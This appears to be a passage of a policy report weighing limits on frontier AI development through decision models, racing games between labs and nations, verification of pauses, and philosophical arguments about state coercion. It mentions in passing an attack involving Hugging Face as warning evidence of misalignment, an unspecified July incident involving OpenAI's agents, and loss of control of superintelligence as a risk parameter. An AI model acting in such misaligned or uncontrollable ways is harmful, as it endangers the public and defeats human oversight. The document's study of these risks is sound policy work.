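Suppose AI brings one unit of benefit in each of two periods, but does four units of damage in each if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. If people could not learn whether AI is harmful, they should use it only when the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If using it fully in the first period would reveal any harm, and they could then stop, they should use it when the chance is below about 39 percent. At 30 percent, for example, they would expect to lose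 0.2 units in the first period but have a 70 percent chance of gaining one unit in the second. The formula in the 2024 manuscript gives 61 percent instead of 39 because of a sign error.

If people can't stop using AI once they have started, the chance to learn whether it is harmful makes both optimists and pessimists more moderate. When the chance of harm is 20 percent, people should begin with about 69 percent of possible uses instead of all of them, because they may discover that AI is harmful. When it is 26 percent, they should begin with about 47 percent instead of none, because they may discover that it is safe.

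Gans mainly has job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks in mind. People can learn from these harms because they survive them. They wouldn't survive extinction, so the case for learning by doing depends on smaller accidents giving enough warning. The Hugging Face attack gave some warning before any release. That suggests researchers can learn a good deal about misalignment without public release, but only after a company has built the system. This research could therefore continue under a rule against releasing a model, but not under a rule against training it.

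### A speed limit that adapts

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, because other people bear some of the harm or it would collect an outsized share of the gains. It may also know more than the regulator. The regulator caps how far the company can scale in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives.

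The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge. The company may go as fast as the cap allows without paying a tax, or it may go more slowly. If a company that likes risk chooses to go more slowly, it has probably seen a reason for caution that would matter even more to everyone else. Society therefore does at least as well as if the regulator had made every decision itself. No other policy can guarantee more, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive cap is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

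The guarantee covers the worst case for what the company knows and wants, but not the worst case for AI itself. To set the cap, the regulator still needs a probability that the technology is dangerous, so a speed limit does not solve the problem of unknown probabilities. The proof also assumes that scaling is irreversible and that there is only one company, with no rivals abroad.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful models have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. They published this in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Their judgment about 2023 is still reasonable, and Amodei shares it, but the attack is the kind of evidence that should lead a regulator to lower an adaptive cap.

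### Delays that are hard to undo

The argument from irreversibility is weaker if a delay could also be permanent. Governments sometimes keep rules long after the reasons for them have gone. Sunstein mentions that philosophers once used maximin to argue against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that both examples now look badly out of date. A country that banned either technology for those reasons could repeal the ban today, but it couldn't recover the lost decades. Even the prospect of a rule can have lasting effects. Gans cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability law.

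In the earlier example with a 4 percent chance of danger, suppose there is some chance that the one-year delay turns into the $500,000 ban even though AI is safe. If the year of research would settle whether AI is dangerous, waiting is still better than allowing AI at once unless that chance is above 74 percent. If research would reveal a real danger only half the time, the threshold is about 48 percent. A ban lasting generations would cost more than $500,000, which would lower both thresholds. But a delay has to be quite likely to become permanent before that risk alone makes waiting the worse choice.

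Losing a lead is a more serious problem, because it could increase the risk of extinction. If a less careful rival doesn't wait and builds AI first, the delay may cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent. When research has only a 50 percent chance of revealing the danger, an increase of 1 percentage point in extinction risk is enough to make waiting worse than allowing AI at once. The increase would have to be almost 3 points if research were certain to settle the question.

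Delay also does irreversible harm, because people die who might have been cured. If safe AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, the extra deaths during a year's delay add about $8,000 per person to the $100,000 cost. If it would prevent half, they add about $40,000. But unlike extinction, delay leaves survivors who can still correct the mistake if delaying was wrong.

An expiry date makes a temporary limit less likely to become permanent, because legislators have to vote to keep the limit. But the limit could then end before researchers have learned enough. The regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model avoids both problems by adjusting the cap whenever the evidence changes, but it cares only about society's welfare. A real regulator might keep a cap too low to avoid blame for an accident, or raise it too soon under pressure from AI companies.

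## Why companies and countries may not limit themselves

A break-even test assumes that someone weighs the risks and benefits for everyone. In practice, a few companies decide how fast to develop AI, and a few governments decide whether to stop them. Each gets a large part of the gain if AI goes well but bears only a small part of the loss if it kills everyone. AI's value can therefore be a reason for government action, because the more companies stand to gain, the more tempted they are to risk other people's lives.

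### How a bad gamble can pay

Suppose a company can release a powerful model now or spend another year making it safe. Releasing it now would earn the company an extra $200 billion and give its customers $300 billion in extra benefits, but would carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. If people around the world value their lives at $1 million on average (less than the American figure, because most are poorer), extinction would cost the 8 billion people alive $8,000 trillion. A 1 in 10,000 chance of that is an expected loss of $800 billion, so releasing the model now would make the world $300 billion worse off.

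The company would gain from the release at much higher risks of extinction than the world should accept. If it is worth $1 trillion and has 5,000 employees who value their lives at $10 million each, extinction would cost its owners and staff $1.05 trillion. A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction is then an expected loss of $105 million, compared with $200 billion of profit. The company would gain at any risk up to 16 percent, while the world should refuse any risk above 1 in 16,000. If the profit and the customers' benefits were both five times as large, those limits would rise to 49 percent and 1 in 3,200.

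Few executives would accept a 16 percent chance of dying for the sake of profit. They might accept 1 in 1,000, about the risk of dying that a healthy person in their early twenties faces over a year and a half. A 1 in 1,000 risk is still 16 times what the world should accept.

### Why lawsuits and insurance fail

Courts usually deal with externalities by making companies pay for the harm they do. A company that expects to pay $1 billion for a $1 billion accident will spend money to avoid it. Sacks and Zuckerberg both rely on this mechanism, but it weakens as the harm grows. If a $1 trillion company kills 10 million people, the damage at $1 million a life is $10 trillion, but the company can pay only $1 trillion before it is bankrupt. After extinction it would pay nothing, because there would be no plaintiffs and no courts. Compulsory insurance has the same flaw. Insurers base premiums on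 the claims they expect to pay, and they would never pay a claim for extinction, so they have no reason to charge a company more for risking it.

Some proposals would make companies pay before a catastrophe, while someone can still collect the money. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do. Before releasing AGI, a company would have to put a large sum in an account controlled by an independent custodian, or raise the money through a catastrophe bond. The company would lose the money if it released the system without an independent safety certificate, even if the system did no harm.

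Tan calculates that, with two competitors, the deposit should be twice what the catastrophe would cost each of them, and admits that nobody could pay this. The formula assumes that a company loses the deposit only if its AI turns out to be misaligned. Under the proposed rule, a company that skips the certificate always loses the deposit, so the deposit can be smaller. If the chance of disaster is 10 percent, it need only be a fifth of the cost to each competitor. That is still unaffordable if the catastrophe is extinction, but even a smaller deposit would discourage some careless releases.

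This scheme amounts to a compulsory test backed by a deposit. A government would have to require the certificate and enforce the penalty, so the scheme is not really an alternative to limits. It also does not reduce the prize, and Tan accepts that a developer who expected to dominate the world might gladly forfeit the money.

### How competition adds to the risk

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, speed makes a company more likely to reach AGI first, and safety makes AGI less likely to kill everyone. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, the companies put more of them into speed, and the risk of extinction rises. Once the number of companies passes a critical level, they all race, even though each expects that achieving AGI would do it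 more harm than good.

A simple example shows why a company might build AGI despite the risk of extinction. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the company that builds it first, and extinction is a loss of 20 for every company. If a rival is already building AGI with a 20 percent risk of extinction, a company that stays out expects to lose 4. If it joins, the risk rises to 22 percent, but the company has an even chance of building AGI first if extinction is avoided. Its expected loss falls to 0.22 × 20 − 0.78 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5. So it joins, although both companies would be better off if neither built AGI.

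This helps explain why AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in AI. Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, points out that such requests may be self-interested, because a rule for everyone frees each company from having to sacrifice safety to keep up. In the model, however, restricting computing power can backfire when there are only a few companies, because they would have used some of it for safety. Mergers can reduce the risk, but they would also give fewer people control over AI, which Nadella and other critics of Amodei's plan already fear.

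Tan's own model reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two players can each pay I to deploy AGI, which is worth V and has a probability π of being safe. If it isn't safe, the catastrophe costs each player D. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so its size doesn't affect a player's choice. A player deploys whenever πV is greater than I. Suppose deployment costs $1 trillion, AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player $50 trillion. Each player will try to deploy first once AGI is worth more than $1.25 trillion. But deployment has a positive expected payoff for that player only if AGI is worth more than $13.75 trillion, and for the two players together only if it is worth more than $26.25 trillion. Tan calls the range from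 $1.25 trillion to $13.75 trillion the "suicide region", which grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

Players that trust themselves more than their rivals are even more eager to deploy first. In the same example, a player that thinks its own AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe, and its rival's only 70 percent, would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing. Tan thinks Amodei, Musk and Altman have used this kind of reasoning to justify taking part in the race.

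The catastrophe cancels out only because Tan assumes that if one player doesn't deploy, the other will immediately deploy something just as dangerous. If waiting led the rival to wait too, the payoff from waiting would be zero, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. The model describes a race in which each side already expects the other to deploy, so it doesn't show that they could never agree to stop. Sharing the prize would also reduce the pressure to race. In the example, if the loser received about 48 percent of AGI's value, neither player would rush to deploy before it was worthwhile for both.

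### What a common rule could change

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares three racing labs with the same labs under a common rule. The labs go through the same stage of development as in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, and racing again takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The rule caps the share of computing power that each lab spends on making models more capable, at the level that maximizes the labs' combined profits. Development then takes 69 months, and the risk falls to 6 percent. If racing carries a 25 percent risk instead, the rule reduces it to about 4 percent. Gan's calculation ignores harm to everyone outside the labs, so the labs would want this rule even if they cared only about their own profits.

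Labs don't slow down by themselves because a lab loses much more by delaying alone than all three lose by delaying together. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab would delay only for a reduction of at least 8.3 points. It needs 0.25 points to make up for earning its profits later, another 0.5 because it ignores the danger to the other two labs, and the remaining 7.5 to make up for a smaller chance of becoming the market leader. If one lab alone slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would slow only a little, and the risk would fall to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three followed the rule.

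On 29 September 2026, Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal safety controls, outside audits and board oversight. It has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, making every lab raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 percent, because the labs also race faster.

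The exact figures deserve little confidence. Gan chose the strength of competition that would make the labs race at the assumed speed, so the model isn't independent evidence that they will. The common rule would also nearly halt capability research, cutting its share of computing power from 50 percent to 0.06 percent. If the rule could delay AI by no more than a year, the risk would still be 47 percent.

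Companies might sometimes slow down even without government limits. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other's progress and can change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed rate. If the danger is great enough, the firms won't race forever, because a disaster would end their profits. At moderate levels of danger they may race or hold back, and at low levels they race. The firms are more likely to hold back than in Tan's model because no single release decides the winner, so each can respond when the other speeds up. Holding back is harder when firms can hide their progress, since one could build a lead before the other noticed.

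A 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction each year hardly affects a firm's expected profits, but it amounts to 8 million expected deaths a year. Firms that care only about profit could therefore race to develop AI at levels of risk that a government should not accept.

### If a rival country carries on

A national law can stop a race between a country's own companies, but not one between countries. The strongest objection to an American limit is Trump's argument that it would help China. If China kept developing AI, the United States would lose some of AI's value and still face the risk, which could grow if Chinese companies were less careful. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used this argument against a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, noting that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of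 investment.

The objection is weaker when the limit is short and the country adopting it is ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops making discoveries, the follower slows down as it runs out of things to copy, and takes 12 months to catch up. The leader can spend that year on safety research. In this model, a one-year pause by the leader alone lowers the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent from a joint pause. A longer pause would let the follower overtake the leader.

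These results assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from both countries' AI. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower finishes too, even a two-year joint pause leaves a 79 percent risk. So a leader may benefit from pausing on its own, but being ahead doesn't protect it from someone else's unsafe system.

### When both countries would rather stop

A longer limit probably requires an agreement. People who think this is impossible often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that disputes this view, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that hopes for a safety treaty seemed "fanciful".

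Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a country's own interest. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause. A country that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while one that wins after pausing has no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, and a loss of control harms each country by C.

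Suppose the countries are equally capable and the loser gets nothing. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins 81.8 percent of the time, and its payoff is 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or about 0.695 − 0.123C. The table shows this payoff and the others for three values of C.

| Country's choice | Rival's choice | Country's payoff | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
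|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.695 − 0.123C | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Pause | Race | 0.182 − 0.123C | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Race | Race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

C is how bad a country thinks losing control would be, relative to how good a safe win would be. When C is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 3, a country should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. When C is 10, it should pause in either case. Mutual restraint becomes stable when C reaches about 1.6 for both countries, and pausing alone becomes worthwhile at about 8.9.

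Between those two values, a country's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. If C is 2, it should pause only if it thinks that likelihood is at least 79 percent. If C is 3, 48 percent is enough. Sharing the benefits also helps. If the loser receives 30 percent of the value of a safe win, a mutual pause is stable once C reaches 0.8. An unequal race makes the weaker country harder to persuade. If the stronger country would win 73 percent of the time when both make the same choice, it would join a mutual pause once C reached 0.4, but the weaker one would not join until C reached 2.8.

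*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gets a similar result from a simpler calculation. A country whose rival has paused should build superintelligence only if the chance of success times its value exceeds the chance of doom times its harm. If doom is nine times as bad as success is good, mutual restraint is stable when the risk of doom is above 10 percent. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also find that cooperation becomes stable when countries believe the harm from rushing exceeds the advantage of being first, though both countries may still race.

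Those models leave out some reasons for pessimism. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a game in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. The possibility of new weapons and preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse, and cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds existential risks that build up over time. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to race, so it shouldn't treat their choices as fixed.

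C depends on who is judging. In the earlier case of 10 percent growth, ten years of AI are worth about $541,000 to an average American, and a life is worth $10 million, so C is about 18. For someone who accepts Bostrom's figures, developing AI safely adds 1,360 years to an average life and extinction removes 40, so C is only 0.03. Even then, mutual restraint would be stable if the losing country received at least 60 percent of the benefits, as it might if cures spread across borders. But Roussel and colleagues' model does not include any harm from delay, so it omits the people who would die during the pause, who are Bostrom's main concern.

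The decision belongs to political leaders, who may fear defeat more than their citizens do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, but they rely largely on American polls, open letters and international summits, which reveal little about what Chinese leaders think.

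### How close China is and what it wants

Chinese models are close to American ones in published rankings. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index as finding that the best US model was 2.7 percent ahead in March. Models from the two countries have swapped places at the top several times since early 2025. These figures don't show how many months China would need to catch up, and public rankings leave out models that companies haven't released.

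The United States has a clearer lead in hardware. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes US companies as still dominant in advanced AI chips. Anthropic, which wants democracies to stay ahead, calls their lead in computing power substantial. But Fudan University reports Anthropic's warning that Chinese labs could narrow the gap between models to a few months by exploiting loopholes in export controls and by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

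China's government is willing to talk, but nobody outside it knows whether it would agree to slow down. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, two years after the last one. Xiao Qian, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing and does not speak for the government, welcomes this in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) and calls for practical cooperation alongside competition. In Washington, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing in September.

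China Books Review's *Before parity* is more skeptical. It argues that, if the history of nuclear weapons is a guide, credible talks about control won't be possible until China has comparable capabilities. If so, China's progress may make serious negotiations more likely, but it would also shorten any pause the United States could safely take alone.

### Whether inspectors could catch a cheat

Any agreement also needs a way to find secret projects. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an opponent of treaties who thinks compliance would be almost impossible to enforce. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, which inspectors could look for. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that inspectors could detect a hidden facility with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. This figure comes from a single analysis, and nobody has established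 the smallest facility inspectors could detect. The paper also says little about deliberate concealment and doesn't explain how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Limits on research are probably harder to verify than limits on large training runs, since a small team can work on better algorithms without a giant data center. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including ways to search for secret projects, monitor high-risk organizations and check what declared chips are doing. It ranks them by an informal judgment of their benefits and drawbacks, so the list is more a research agenda than proof that verification would work.

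Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every cheat. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan supposes that keeping an agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1, and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country resumes the race. When the probability of this is d, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2d on average, which is no more than keeping the agreement once d reaches 32 percent. But if a country's leaders misjudged the odds and cheated anyway, they would still succeed 68 percent of the time at that detection rate.

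Verification also gets harder as a pause goes on. If countries keep adding chips, a follower that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, while one that starts after a year needs 8.6 months and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Inspectors then have to detect cheating sooner, which costs more. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth the cost of inspection after about 19 months. Halving that cost extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes even a short one unworkable. The payoffs in the example are invented, but the problem is real, and limiting the growth of computing power would ease it.

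Good inspection could even create a danger near the end of a race. Tan expects countries to slow down while they can see that their rivals are far from AGI. But a country that learned its rival was about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat. Tan therefore recommends pairing inspection with an agreement to share the benefits, so that the country in second place has less to fear from losing.

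## Whether preventing extinction is a legitimate reason for state coercion

Premise 4 is the claim that a state may coerce people to prevent extinction. A law that requires companies to run a safety test before training a new model ultimately threatens anyone who ignores it with fines or prison. An engineer who thinks the danger is imaginary could accept that the law passes a cost-benefit test on the government's figures and still ask what gives the government the right to enforce it.

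### Protection and harm to others

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a government would live in constant fear of violent death, so they have good reason to obey a ruler who keeps them safe. He wrote that "the end of obedience is protection", and that the duty to obey lasts only as long as the ruler can protect people. A state that let a company kill everyone would have failed at its most basic task. But Hobbes gave his ruler almost unlimited power, and John Locke replied that it would be foolish to escape from polecats and foxes only to be eaten by lions. The need for protection can therefore justify a state's use of force, but it doesn't determine how much force is legitimate.

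John Stuart Mill set a tighter limit on coercion in *On Liberty* (1859). His harm principle allows society to coerce adults only to prevent harm to others, never merely for their own good. The principle permits restrictions on training a dangerous AI model, because nearly all the people it could kill have no part in developing it. Mill thought "a definite risk of damage" was enough to bring an action within the reach of the law, even if the harm wasn't certain.

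Mill was wary of prevention, though, because almost any freedom could help someone do harm, and a government could use that as an excuse to restrict it. His example was poison, which has innocent uses as well as murderous ones. He opposed banning its sale and preferred to make sellers record each buyer's name and purpose. Applied to AI, this reasoning favors the mildest limit that works, and supports a ban only if tests and records would leave too much danger.

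### Imposing a risk without consent

Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the stranger never finds out. Most people think the man wronged the stranger, although he did no physical harm. Some philosophers explain this by treating risk as a harm in itself, because it frustrates people's wish not to be in danger. Others think people have a right not to have risks imposed on them.

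If people have a right not to have risks imposed on them, it can't be absolute. In 1974 the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm could be and still violate someone's rights. If any chance at all were enough, anyone could forbid their neighbors to drive, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out, human society would be impossible. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways around this. One is to set a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights. The other is to let people impose risks if they compensate those whose rights they infringe. The paper finds serious practical problems with both.

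Compensation and risk thresholds are even harder to apply to extinction. Nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A threshold also has to account for how many people are in danger. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a single neighbor may be small enough to ignore, but the same chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A threshold that allowed only as many expected deaths as the risk to the neighbor would prohibit anything with more than a one-in-8-quadrillion chance of causing extinction, and no one could show that a new technology was that safe.

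A more promising idea is that people may impose risks on one another as part of a fair exchange. I may drive past your house because you may drive past mine, and we both gain from having cars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. AI development doesn't clearly meet this standard. A few companies expose 8 billion people to a risk, and most of those people expose nobody to anything comparable. They can't escape the risk by moving away or refusing to use chatbots. The system could still work to their advantage if the risk is small and AI brings them cures and higher incomes, but a company that profits from taking the risk is badly placed to decide this for them.

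Nozick also thought that a state owes compensation to some of the people it restricts. Someone with epilepsy who is barred from driving should receive it, because driving is an ordinary activity and losing it is a serious disadvantage. He did not extend this to people who play Russian roulette with others or use an unusually dangerous manufacturing process. Training a frontier model is much closer to the manufacturing process than to driving. So although Nozick wanted the state to do little more than prevent force, theft and fraud, his view allows it to stop a company from endangering everyone.

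Some lawyers, including Druzin and colleagues, go further and argue that the human right to life obliges states to act. Premise 4 is only that governments are permitted to act, which is easier to defend.

### The public-justification objection

Mill's principle leaves open who decides whether a risk is real. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think explaining a policy matters most when its burdens are heavy and fall unevenly. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The people who benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a danger they may have good reason to doubt.

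Philosophers call this requirement public justification. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, a law that coerces people is justified only when each of them has good enough reason to support it.

Most versions of this standard depend on what people would accept if they reasoned well and were willing to treat others fairly. A law therefore doesn't need everyone's actual agreement, and a murderer's dislike of the law against murder doesn't count. But the standard is demanding, because a law fails it if even one reasonable person lacks sufficient reason to endorse that law.

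The best-known version comes from John Rawls, who thought that citizens should decide fundamental political questions by public reason, arguing from values that all reasonable citizens can share, such as freedom and equality, and not from a particular religion or philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, they should also rely on widely accepted truths, and on scientific conclusions only when these are not controversial.

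Estimates of extinction risk fail this last test, since the medians for different groups range from 0.38 to 25 percent. But Rawls also specifically excluded elaborate economic theories that are in dispute, and the forecasts of 10 percent growth are at least as disputed as the theories he had in mind. So if disputed risk estimates can't justify government limits on AI, the growth forecasts can't be used to oppose those limits either.

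Public reason also excludes some moral arguments on both sides. A government couldn't justify a ban by the interests of trillions of possible future people, which is one reason Shulman and Thornley rely on benefits to living citizens. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Rawls counted utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize total well-being, among the doctrines that reasonable people can reject. His rule governs political power rather than engineers' private hopes, but a government would break it by declining to limit AI for the sake of those hopes.

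### Whether the replies succeed

The first reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that everyone values survival. Nearly everyone does, which distinguishes a limit on AI from a law that enforces a religion. But a shared aim doesn't justify every law that serves it. A government that banned radio telescopes for fear of attracting hostile aliens would also be trying to save everyone, but astronomers could reasonably object that it had no evidence that aliens exist.

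Supporters of limits can add that the disagreement is about facts, not ultimate values. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the first cause Rawls gives for reasonable disagreement is complex and conflicting evidence. The philosopher Jonathan Quong offers a better version, in which public reason excludes religious arguments because the two sides have no common ground from which to settle their disagreement. People who disagree about AI mostly want the same thing and accept the same kinds of evidence. They can argue about what OpenAI's agents did in July, and a new incident or a better test could change their minds.

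A government also shouldn't need as much proof as a scientific journal. Scientists try to avoid announcing an effect that doesn't exist, even if this means missing some real ones. An airline that suspects an engine fault should instead risk a false alarm and delay the flight, because grounding a sound plane is a much smaller mistake than flying a faulty one. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they think that when a policy has lower stakes, it matters less whether a forecast would satisfy every reasonable person. Their concession allows for a short compulsory test but not a ban.

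The most forceful reply is that people can reasonably reject being put in danger. A nurse in Ohio may refuse a risk that rests on a disputed assurance of safety, just as the engineer may refuse a rule that rests on a disputed risk. A defender of the objection would answer that only coercive laws need public justification, and that leaving AI alone coerces nobody. But exempting government inaction from justification is itself controversial. The state is also not really inactive, because the law already uses force to protect AI development. If the nurse broke into a data center to stop a training run, the police would arrest her, and she can ask for a justification of that too.

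If reasonable people can reject both a limit on AI development and the absence of one, public reason doesn't determine which to adopt. Most of its defenders accept this and think citizens should then use a fair procedure, such as a vote in a legislature. Rawls applied the requirement only to constitutional essentials and basic justice, and let citizens vote as they liked on most ordinary legislation. Requiring a two-month safety test looks like ordinary legislation. An indefinite ban on a field of research, with inspectors monitoring computers around the world, would affect basic liberties and need a much better justification.

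People can also support the same law for different reasons. Some philosophers, including Gerald Gaus, think a law is publicly justified if each person has a good reason of their own to endorse it. A bank may want frontier models tested because it fears cyberattacks, a hospital because it fears engineered diseases, and an AI researcher because she fears extinction. They don't have to agree on how likely each danger is. A ban on superintelligence has less support of this kind, because many people who fear cyberattacks would think it went too far.

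### The claims of people who would die waiting

A cancer patient who might have lived if AI had arrived a year earlier has an obvious complaint against a delay. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offered a way to assess such complaints in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He thinks an action is wrong if it breaks rules nobody could reasonably reject, and that people should find those rules by comparing individuals' objections instead of adding them up.

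Suppose safe AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths and give each person it saved ten more years. Someone who would otherwise die during a one-year delay then loses a one-in-ten chance of ten years, or one year on average. If the delay lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, a child who could expect 80 more years gains 0.08 years, or about 29 days. Comparing these two people, the patient has much the stronger complaint. Adding up everyone's interests reverses the result:

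lost by people who would die during the delay: 62 million × 1 year = 62 million years

gained by everyone: 8 billion × 40 years × 0.001 = 320 million years

Some of Scanlon's followers would also reverse it without adding up people's losses. They compare what each person would lose if things went badly, without discounting the loss by its probability. The child would lose 80 years of life and the patient ten.

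The two complaints also differ morally. The child would die because of what a company did, while the patient would die of cancer. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, and few believe that a sick person may put everyone else in danger to get a cure. The patient still has a complaint, because a government that delays AI is preventing other people from helping, which is worse than not helping.

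Governments already use coercion to protect lives when they keep untested drugs off the market. In 2007 a US appeals court ruled, in a case brought by the patient group Abigail Alliance, that terminally ill people have no constitutional right to experimental drugs that the regulator hasn't approved. Congress gave some of them access in 2018. Those patients wanted to risk only their own lives, so the case for stopping them was weaker than the case for stopping someone who would risk everyone's. People who might die waiting for AI therefore can't veto limits on its development, but they have a strong claim that the limits should last no longer than necessary and should spare medical work that adds little to the danger.

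### The lawsuits over a particle collider

Courts have had to consider whether an experiment might destroy the Earth. The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, smashes subatomic particles together at very high energies. Before it began operating in 2008, a few people feared it might create a tiny black hole that would grow and swallow the planet. CERN, the European organization that runs the collider, published a safety review that found no reason for concern.

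Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued several US agencies that had helped pay for the Large Hadron Collider. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case without deciding whether the collider was safe. The environmental law they relied on applied only to a "major Federal action", and the court found that the US role did not qualify. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. The plaintiffs also cited a European document on the precautionary principle, but it had no force in American law.

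They lost again on appeal. The ruling, reprinted in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), required a "credible threat of harm". The judges thought Wagner had shown only a speculative fear, and that an order against the US government wouldn't stop CERN. These decisions were about who may sue whom, and don't imply that Congress lacks the power to restrict a dangerous experiment in the United States.

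*The Black Hole Case* (2009) explores a problem for a court that did consider the danger. If judges relied only on multiplying each harm by its probability, anyone with a doomsday theory could stop any experiment. When a plaintiff asks for an immediate halt to some activity, American judges weigh the harm to each side, sometimes only days after the lawsuit begins. A halt would have idled thousands of workers at CERN, but the harm on the other side was the loss of the Earth and everyone on it. That loss is so large that it outweighs almost any other harm, even when it is extremely unlikely. With nearly 7 billion people alive at the time, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing them all came to about seven expected deaths.

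The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) came closer to stating a general rule. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometers from the collider, wanted Germany, as a member of CERN, to make CERN run the machine at lower energies. The judges accepted that the state has a duty to protect life, and that it must act at lower probabilities when the possible harm is greater. By their standard, scientists must be able to rule out, for practical purposes, that a research project will cause a disaster of "apocalyptic" size. If experts discuss a plausible way for such a disaster to happen, or can't fully exclude one, the state must take suitable precautions.

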